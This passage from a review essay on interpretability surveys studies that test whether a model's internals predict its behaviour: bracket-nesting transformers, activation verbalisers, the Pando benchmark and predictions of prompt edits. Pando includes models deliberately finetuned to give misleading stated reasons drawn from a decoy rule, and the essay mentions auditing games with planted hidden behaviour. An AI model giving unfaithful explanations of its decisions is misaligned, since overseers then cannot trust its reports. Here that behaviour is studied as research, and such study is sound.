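Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, studied many small models in place of one large one. They trained 270 transformers with one to three layers to label strings of brackets as true or false. Two rules fitted the training data equally well:

- Equal count: the string has as many opening brackets as closing ones.
- Nesting: the counts are equal, and no point in the string has more closing brackets than opening ones before it.

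| String | Equal count | Nesting | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | True | True | Training |
| ((() | False | False | Training |
|)( | True | False | Unfamiliar test only |

Every model reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. The team then tested them on 1,000 strings like the one in the last row, counting "false" as correct, so a model that follows the nesting rule scores 100% and one that follows equal count scores 0%. Of the 270 models, 66 scored exactly 0% and 28 scored at least 90%. Changing only the initial weights or the order of the training data could move the score by more than 90 points. Nobody could have predicted these differences from accuracy on familiar strings, because it was nearly the same for every model.

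The researchers looked for clues in the models' attention heads. Each model classifies a string at a marker after its end, where each head divides its attention among the brackets. In the string `())(`, the running count of opening minus closing brackets is 1, 0, −1, 0, so the third bracket violates the nesting rule by taking the count below zero. A head that gives this bracket 70% of its attention and the others 10% each separates the violation from the rest. The team called a head hierarchical if it separated violations in this way, by giving them either more or less attention than other brackets, on at least 80% of the relevant strings.

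Models with a hierarchical head on familiar strings usually followed the nesting rule on unfamiliar ones. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head scored above 50% on the unfamiliar strings. About a third of the models that scored above 50% had no such head, so a model may be able to implement nesting without one. One-layer models had no hierarchical heads, and none of them learned the nesting rule.

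### How much the interpretation contributed

A sceptic might say that the way a model was trained already reveals which rule it will follow. The team tested this by predicting the rule for models it had set aside:

| Basis for the prediction | AUC, random models set aside | AUC, new training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Hierarchical head present | 0.85 | 0.73 |
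| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |

Depth, width and weight decay (a training penalty that shrinks weights) were together the best predictor in the random test. But when the team set aside every model with a particular depth and weight decay, these settings had almost no predictive value for those models, while the internal signs still had some.

The simple statistics in the last row did slightly better than the hierarchical heads, which makes it harder to credit human understanding. These statistics measure properties such as how concentrated a head's attention is, without reference to nesting. The heads still have one advantage, which is that they can be used to choose which rule to predict before anyone has seen a model's unfamiliar behaviour. A classifier built on the statistics has to learn this from other models whose behaviour is known.

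The team repeated the study with 79 larger models, each with about 19 million parameters, that turned English statements into questions. In training, "My dog does like the ravens that do dance" became "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" A model could learn to move either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary, because in training these were the same word. They differ in "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", which becomes "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?" if the model moves the main clause's auxiliary and "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" if it moves the first one.

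Here the predictive feature was an attention head that attended substantially to the main auxiliary on familiar sentences. Its presence predicted which rule a model preferred, with an AUC of 0.76. The published figures imply that about 53 of the 79 models preferred the main-clause rule, so always guessing this rule would be right for 67% of models. Among models with the head, 76% preferred the main-clause rule.

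The team named this head "Main Auxiliary-Detecting", and it does correlate with later behaviour. But in the familiar sentences the main auxiliary is always the first one, so those sentences can't establish whether the head detects the main auxiliary or just the first one.

### When a predictive head works against the rule

If hierarchical heads implement the nesting rule, disabling them should weaken it. The team tested this on the bracket models by forcing every head to spread its attention evenly, and checked the result by disabling single heads. The effect depended on the type of head:

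- A violation-detecting head always attends to the brackets that break the nesting rule.
- A sign-matching head does so only if the last bracket is itself a violation, and otherwise attends to the brackets that obey the rule.

After the ablation, models with violation-detecting heads followed the nesting rule less, as expected, but models with sign-matching heads followed it more. So having a sign-matching head predicted that a model would follow the nesting rule, even though the head apparently suppressed that behaviour.

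The reversal occurred when the team classified heads by their behaviour on the unfamiliar strings, a detail the paper's abstract omits. The prediction, however, relied on heads classified on familiar strings, and ablating either type of those heads tended to weaken the nesting rule. This may be partly because heads change roles. Of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings, 25% consistently attended to violations on unfamiliar ones, so a correct description of their behaviour on familiar strings would not have predicted what they did on unfamiliar ones.

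In the question-forming models, ablating the predictive heads changed the average score on unfamiliar sentences by less than one percentage point, so the heads predicted the rule but did not seem to help the models apply it. Li and colleagues describe the reversal in the bracket models as proof that such cases exist, not as a general result.

They also compared the ablation's effects on familiar and unfamiliar strings. It reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had substantial effects on unfamiliar ones, and the two effects had a correlation of just 0.24 across models. A low correlation is partly to be expected when one effect hardly varies, but the ablation's effect on familiar strings still did little to predict how much a model would depend on its attention patterns on unfamiliar ones. The team suspects that backup routes compensate for the loss on familiar strings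 but become unreliable on others.

### A rule that reappeared

Some one-layer models followed neither rule on the unfamiliar strings. They answered "true" whenever a string began with an opening bracket. On familiar strings, this shortcut would give the right answer for every true example but only half of the false ones, for an accuracy of 75%. These models scored at least 99% on familiar strings, so they can't have been relying on it there.

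The shortcut governed 18 of the 30 one-layer models trained without weight decay and none of those trained with it. Many other one-layer models seemed to use it for a time during training. The researchers therefore suspect that the shortcut is left over from early training, that the finished model suppresses it on familiar strings but not on unfamiliar ones, and that weight decay removes it by shrinking weights that no longer help. They inferred this from the models' behaviour and did not locate the circuit.

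If they are right, these models resemble the toy network with a switch, where a part that has no visible effect on familiar data controls the network's behaviour when conditions change.

### Do the two studies conflict?

Huang and colleagues conclude that causal features are the most robust predictors of behaviour, while Li and colleagues predict behaviour from features that may have no causal role. The conclusions are compatible because Huang and colleagues compared features inside one model, to find which can be used to tell right answers from wrong ones, and Li and colleagues compared different models, to find which rule each one follows.

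A feature can be correlated with a rule across models and still work against the rule within each model that has it. Suppose models with a sign-matching head average 80% on the nesting test and models without one average 30%, but disabling the head in a model that scores 80% raises its score to 85%. The head then predicts a high score although it lowers the score slightly. This could happen if training that produces the nesting rule also tends to produce the head. Li and colleagues compare their approach to genetics, where researchers have linked red hair to tolerance of painkillers. Hair colour can help predict a patient's response to painkillers, but dyeing the hair should not change that response.

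The studies differ somewhat on how far causal findings carry over. Huang and colleagues located variables on familiar prompts and found them useful on unfamiliar ones. In the bracket models, the effects of ablation on familiar strings carried over poorly to unfamiliar ones. One likely reason is that Huang and colleagues kept the task the same, while Li and colleagues chose strings on which two previously equivalent rules give different answers. Counterfactual simulation also retests the variable on every new prompt, so it doesn't rely on an earlier ablation result.

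Some later work combines the two approaches by using circuits to compare models. *Inside-Out* derives measures from the circuits of vision transformers and uses them to choose a model for new, unlabelled data or to monitor a model after its release. *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (2026) ranks models by comparing circuits extracted from their weights. It proves that a model with perfect accuracy under a shift must keep the same circuit for each class of input and keep the circuits for different classes distinct. The proof does not show that a model with stable circuits will be accurate.

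Whether circuits stay the same depends partly on how researchers look for them. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes a method that leaves out doubtful components. The researchers extracted a circuit for each class of object on ordinary photographs and again on shifted images. They measured overlap as the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either. The overlap was generally higher than for standard methods. On ImageNet-O, a set of anomalous images, it varied greatly from class to class for both the new and the standard methods.

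### Is prediction enough?

Li and colleagues defend their approach with instrumentalism, the view in the philosophy of science that the purpose of a theory is to predict what we observe. Realists, by contrast, hold that a good theory describes things that exist, such as quarks. For an instrumentalist, "the model represents nesting" is a useful part of a theory if it helps to predict how the model treats new strings, whether or not any component implements nesting. *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation* (Kaufmann, Li and colleagues, 2024), an earlier workshop paper on the same bracket task, challenged the idea that only interventions can explain a model's behaviour.

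They add that interventions can also mislead. When biologists edit a gene with CRISPR, the edit can trigger p53, a protein that suppresses tumours. Cells with a faulty p53 response are then more likely to survive, so an experimenter may unknowingly study an unusual set of cells. Disabling part of a neural network may likewise disturb other parts too, or have no effect because another part compensates. A failed ablation is therefore only weak evidence against a proposed mechanism.

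The case for requiring causes is that a correlation found in one setting may not hold in another. Joshi and colleagues argue that researchers need causal assumptions to connect activations to high-level structures that stay the same across conditions. The bracket models give a small-scale example of a correlation weakening, as the AUC of the hierarchical-head rule fell from 0.85 to 0.73 in new training settings. Without knowing why the heads accompany the rule, researchers cannot predict in which settings the correlation will fail.

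Causes also matter to anyone who wants to change a model. An engineer who saw that sign-matching heads are correlated with the nesting rule, and disabled those heads to weaken the rule, could strengthen it instead. For prediction alone, a well-tested correlation may be enough, but testing it takes many comparable models whose behaviour in the new condition is already known. Li and colleagues were able to train hundreds of small models for this purpose, which would be impractical with the largest models.

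The bracket study is mainly evidence that a model's internals can contain information about how it will extrapolate that its outputs on familiar inputs lack. It is weaker evidence that this information has to come from a mechanistic explanation, since uninterpreted attention statistics worked about as well.

### Measured against a fair test

Both studies come closer than the probe benchmarks to a fair test of the extrapolation claim:

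| Requirement | Huang and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation fixed in advance | Yes: accounts from earlier research, located on familiar prompts | Partly: an attention pattern, without an account of how it produces the rule |
| Predictions of the model's own behaviour | Yes, but only whether an answer already given is right | Yes: which rule the model will apply |
| A real shift | Yes, though the task stays the same | Yes: strings and sentences that separate two rules |
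| Behavioural rival with equal data and effort | Partly: the model's confidence, but no freedom to run new tests | No |
| Check by intervention in the new condition | Partly | Yes, and it counted against a simple causal reading |

Huang and colleagues only partly meet the last requirement, because they moved activations from unfamiliar prompts into familiar runs but not the other way. For example, they did not repair the position variable in a run on Chinese names and check whether a wrong answer became right.

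The largest gap in both studies is in the comparison with behavioural testing. In the bracket task, a tester free to design inputs could learn a great deal from two short strings, `())(` and `)(`. A model that follows equal count calls both true, one that follows nesting calls both false, and one that uses the first-bracket shortcut calls only `())(` true. Few of the models followed a rule perfectly, so a careful tester would want more strings, but this would still be far less work than classifying attention heads.

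The tester can do this only because the competing rules are known. Nobody has a list of the rules that fit a large language model's training data but give different outputs on other inputs, so a sign inside the model might help the tester decide which inputs to try. Neither study measured whether it does, because in both the researchers chose the unfamiliar inputs themselves.

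## Whether looking inside a model helps to predict its decisions

Without a behavioural rival, an interpretability tool can look useful only because nobody asked the model an obvious question.

Suppose a bank uses a language model that turns down every loan applicant under 25, and researchers want to predict its decisions from ten past cases. A tool that reads the model's internals highlights the applicant's age, and the predictions improve. The improvement seems to come from looking inside the model, but if the model answers "because the applicant is 23" when asked for its reason, the researchers could have got the same improvement by prompting it. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call this problem the elicitation confounder.

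### Verbalisers that needed only the text

A related problem affects verbalisers, language models that read another model's activations and answer questions about them in ordinary language. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested two such methods on a benchmark used in earlier work. In a typical item, the target model reads a text about the United States, and the verbaliser receives the activations and has to name the country's currency.

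As a control, the team gave an ordinary copy of the model the text and the question, but no activations. The table gives average accuracy over six kinds of question:

| Method | What it reads | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) | Activations at every token | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | Activations at one token | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| No verbaliser | The text itself | 0.64 | 0.68 |

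The team trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from Llama's activations. Answering from the reconstructed text also gave an average accuracy of 0.64. So a verbaliser could do well by recovering the text and using facts about currencies stored in its own weights, without revealing anything about the facts stored in the target model.

To test whether the answers reflect the target models' knowledge, Li and colleagues finetuned these models on biographies of invented people. In one version, the facts fitted the names, so one could often guess a person's country from the name. LIT named the right country 72% of the time. When the team shuffled the facts among the people, names no longer helped, and LIT's accuracy fell to 3%, even though the target model had learned the shuffled facts. LIT's answers matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones. With made-up countries, foods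 and games, neither method got any answers right.

These experiments used eight-billion-parameter models and mostly factual questions. The team still considers verbalisers promising, but a good score on such a benchmark is not evidence that verbalisers reveal anything that isn't already in the input.

### A limit on what a tool can add

The elicitation confounder has a mathematical form. Zhong and colleagues prove that

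0 ≤ Acc\*(D, V, W) − Acc\*(D, V) ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

The terms are:

- X is a new input, and Y is the model's yes-or-no decision on it.
- D is the record of earlier inputs and the model's decisions on them.
- V is the explanation that the model gives when someone asks for one.
- W is the output of the interpretability tool.
- Acc\* is the highest accuracy that any predictor could achieve from X and the items in brackets.
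- I(Y; W | D, V, X) is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much W reduces uncertainty about Y, on average, for someone who already has D, V and X.

The gain from a tool depends on how much it reveals about the decision beyond the record and the model's own explanation. The gain can't be negative, because an ideal predictor can ignore useless information. If the explanation from the bank's model contains its whole rule, the mutual information is zero and no tool can improve the best possible predictions. If the mutual information is 0.02 nats (one bit is about 0.69 nats), the gain is at most √0.01, or ten percentage points.

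This limit applies to ideal predictors. A real predictor may overlook a pattern in the record and benefit from a tool that points to it, even if the tool adds no new information. The tool may also distract the predictor and make its predictions worse.

### 720 models with known rules

To measure how much tools help in practice, the team finetuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, each on a randomly chosen rule. The models decide whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film or whether a request violates a policy. Every input has ten named fields, such as a car's brand, colour, fuel economy and price, and the rule is a decision tree that uses one to four of them. A tree that uses two fields might accept a used car if it costs less than $20,000 and a new one if it costs more than $60,000.

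All the models learned to make decisions by their true rule, but they learned to explain those decisions in different ways:

- No explanation: the training examples contained only decisions.
- Faithful: each decision came with a short reason taken from the true rule.
- Misleading: each decision came with a reason taken from a decoy rule that used entirely different fields.

The researchers then gave GPT-5.1 ten random inputs with the model's decisions and had it write a rule. GPT-4.1 applied this rule to 90 other inputs, and the score was the share of the model's decisions it predicted correctly. In some runs, GPT-5.1 also received the output of one interpretability tool for the same ten inputs. In others, it received what the model wrote after "yes, because" or "no, because", which amounts to asking the model for its reason.

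The tools included a gradient method, which measures how much a tiny change to each word's vector would shift the balance between "yes" and "no", and relevance patching, a refinement of that method. The logit lens applies the model's final step to earlier layers to show which words the model would predict from them. Another tool compared activations with the vectors of individual words. The SAE tool listed influential latents with their descriptions, and circuit tracing produced a graph of how internal units affect one another and the answer.

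| Evidence in addition to the ten examples | No explanation | Faithful | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's stated reason | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Gradient | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Similarity to word vectors | 74.6% | 73.5% | 75.1% |
| SAE latents | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
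| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |
| None, with a tree search in place of GPT-5.1 | 77.1% | 76.3% | 78.5% |

Each figure is an average over about 240 models, with a 90% confidence interval of roughly two points either way.

The "faithful" column contains a clear case of the elicitation confounder. Relevance patching gained 6.4 points over the examples alone, but asking the model for its reason gained 8.8. Without that comparison, the patching result would look like a success for interpretability.

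When explanations were absent or misleading, the two gradient methods scored about 3 to 5 points higher than the examples alone. SAE latents, the logit lens and the comparison with word vectors stayed within about a point of the examples alone in every column, and circuit tracing scored up to 2.3 points lower. Misleading reasons did some harm, because GPT-5.1 then put the decoy rule's fields into its own rule more often than expected by chance.

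Relevance patching also helped more when the rule was easier and when fewer examples were available. Without explanations, it raised accuracy from 83.9% to 90.4% for rules with two fields, but only from 57.2% to 60.8% for rules with four. With three examples instead of ten, it led by about ten points when explanations were absent or misleading, and the gap narrowed with more examples.

Relevance patching was much better at identifying which fields mattered. GPT-5.1's rules had an average F1 of 78% on this measure with relevance patching and 62% without it when there were no explanations. Knowing the fields is only part of the task, because a tree with four fields has 15 decision points and the thresholds can differ between branches.

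### How much was in the examples?

The tree search in the last row used no internal evidence and no language model. It generated 200,000 random decision trees, kept those that fitted the ten examples and combined their votes on each new input. It did about as well as the gradient method, and in the misleading condition it almost matched relevance patching.

The tree search had an unfair advantage, because it was built to look for decision trees and nobody told GPT-5.1 that the rule was a decision tree. But its score means that the ten examples contained more information than GPT-5.1 used. Some of the gain from gradient methods may therefore have come from help with reasoning about the examples, and the mathematical limit does not cover that kind of help. Relevance patching probably supplied some new information too, since it identified the relevant fields better than the tree search did,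 with an F1 of 78% against 68%.

The experiment also departs from the formula, which is about what a tool adds for someone who already has the model's explanation. In the main comparison, GPT-5.1 received either a tool's output or the model's stated reason, never both. The results therefore don't show how much relevance patching would have added to a faithful explanation.

### What the input says and what decides the output

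Zhong and colleagues investigated why most of the tools failed, using 80 of the car-buying models. For each input, they worked out how much importance a tool assigned to each of five fields. They then calculated how much of the variation in these scores depended on which field it was, on the field's value, and on whether the field was part of the model's rule:

| Tool | Which field it is | Added by its value | Added by being in the rule |
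|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 3.4% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| Gradient | 5.3% | 2.0% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| SAE, most active latents | 10.2% | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| SAE, most distinctive latents | 32.9% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| SAE, latents ranked by gradient | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The input contains each field's identity and value. Only the last column concerns what decides the output, and only the gradient methods have substantial figures there. For example, one model accepted used cars and rejected new ones. On one input, relevance patching gave the car's condition the highest score, 7.85, and its colour the lowest, 0.91. The SAE's list for the same input included latents for the condition of goods, but also latents for BMW, car safety and specific models of car. All of these can be active because the text mentions a car, whether or not they affect the decision.

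The gradient method computes, for each token t,

score(t) = size of ∂(logit of "yes" − logit of "no") / ∂e(t)

where e(t) is the token's vector at the start of the network, and a logit is a word's score before the model converts scores into probabilities. To compute this, one has to work backwards from the answer through every layer, so the result depends on the later layers, unlike a probe's score or a list of the most active latents.

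Ranking the latents by gradient did not solve the problem. GPT-5.1 saw descriptions of the latents, and those of the top-ranked ones hardly ever mentioned the fields. In the used-car example, the latent with the strongest influence in the last layer supposedly detects "terms related to artistic or cultural expressions". The variance analysis also scored SAEs by whether the descriptions mentioned a field, so it can't distinguish bad latents from bad descriptions. Another possible cause is that the SAEs were fitted to Gemma before it was finetuned. The team tried mixing general text into the finetuning data, partly to keep the models closer to the original, but SAEs still gave no clear advantage.

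### A better test, but not of extrapolation

Pando comes closer to testing explanations than comparing probes does. It requires someone to write down a rule before predicting the model's own decisions, and the rule can turn out to be wrong. It also includes a baseline that uses the same examples without internal evidence.

The rule that Pando asks for describes only a model's inputs and outputs. "Yes if the car does at most 32 miles per gallon" can predict decisions perfectly without identifying any component that compares the fuel economy with 32. Pando therefore tests whether internal evidence helps someone find a behavioural rule. Relevance patching succeeded at this, which is evidence that looking inside a model can be useful, but its success did not require a mechanistic explanation.

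A fair test of extrapolation has five requirements, and the most important one this benchmark fails to meet is a real shift between the examples and the test inputs. The 90 test inputs come from the same random process as the ten examples, so a rule could do well on the benchmark and still fail on inputs of a different kind.

Gradients might still help with extrapolation. In the toy network with a switch, ablations on familiar data gave no evidence that x3 mattered. But in the 25 of every 1,000 familiar examples where x1 is 1 and x2 is 0, the gradient of the output with respect to x3 is −1. Anyone who computed it would know to test what happens when x3 changes. Pando does not show whether gradients would reveal such switches in a language model.

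The behavioural method that Pando used for comparison was also weak, because it could not choose its own inputs. A tester who can query the model freely can change one field at a time and see whether the decision changes. Pando confirmed which fields each finished model used in this way, drawing new values for one field 10,000 times while keeping the others fixed. The gain from gradient methods therefore matters most when queries are scarce or expensive.

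When a tool fails in Pando, the cause may be the tool itself or how GPT-5.1 used it. Circuit tracing produced so much output that the researchers had to cut it to about 200,000 tokens. The gradient scores were already added up for each field and came with a note that high-scoring fields were more likely to be in the rule. These differences in presentation could explain some of the difference in the tools' results.

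The team addressed the problem partly by having Claude Code, a coding agent, spend about 25 hours trying to improve the procedure. It tested 78 variants, including several that used SAE latents, attention weights or probes. The best combined relevance patching with the model's stated reasons, and beat relevance patching alone by only one or two points. Presentation is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, though the agent may have missed a good use for SAE latents.

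### Behaviour that nobody planted

Researchers chose the rules in Pando, and natural behaviour may be easier or harder to explain. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested tools on surprising behaviour, most of which they found in real conversations. In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a program containing the function randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, it gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when the correct range is 2 to 11. When the researchers renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made this mistake in only one of 30.

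They turned many such experiments into prediction tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 read the original conversation and a proposed edit to the prompt, then estimated the probability that the edit would substantially change how often the behaviour occurred. They found the correct answers by running the edited prompts. An edit counted as having an effect if it changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if it changed the rate by at most 15.

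In some runs, Opus could also consult a tool up to five times. The tools were an SAE and two kinds of verbaliser: activation oracles, which answer questions about activations, and natural-language autoencoders, which describe them freely. For either target model, none of the three tools made Opus's predictions better than reading the conversation alone. The result was the same with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as predictors. Claude Fable 5 searched overnight for better prompts and settings, but this did not help either.

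The tools' output improved some predictions and worsened others. It almost always mentioned both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour, but hardly ever how the two were related. Among edits that did change the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly stated a causal link between the two in only 0.6% of cases. SAE latents had a similar problem in Pando, where their descriptions covered the contents of the input but not what mattered to the decision.

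The same kinds of tool have helped in auditing games, where researchers use finetuning to plant the hidden behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that this success may not carry over to natural behaviour. However, their study did not include gradient methods, the only family that helped in Pando. It also excluded steering and patching, because a predictor that could intervene on the model might come close to running the experiment instead of predicting its result.

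Predicting how an edit to a prompt will affect a model's decision is closer to extrapolation than predicting more decisions of the same kind is, because the edited prompt is new and the model's behaviour may change. But many of the edits are small, and the comparison does not measure how the tools' usefulness changes as prompts become less familiar.

### Will a correct answer survive a change in the problem?

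In the *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026), a competition on olympiad mathematics, Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues ask entrants to predict whether a model that has solved a problem will also solve deliberately altered versions of it. For example, the organisers can replace the side lengths in a geometry problem with variables and generate new problems that can be solved by the same method. A model that really uses the method should solve most of them.

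The proposal reports early results for DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model. A probe on its activations was right up to 58% of the time, compared with 69% for a classifier based on the model's confidence as it wrote out its reasoning and 50% for guessing. The margins of error are about 8 and 10 points, so a larger sample could easily reverse the order. The confidence classifier is not a purely behavioural method, because it needs more than the text of the answer, though the competition's rules list token probabilities among "black-box statistics".

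Entrants may also use weights and activations, but they don't have to explain how the model solves a problem. A winning entry would therefore be evidence about mechanistic explanation only if its predictions came from such an explanation and beat those of the best entry that didn't use one.
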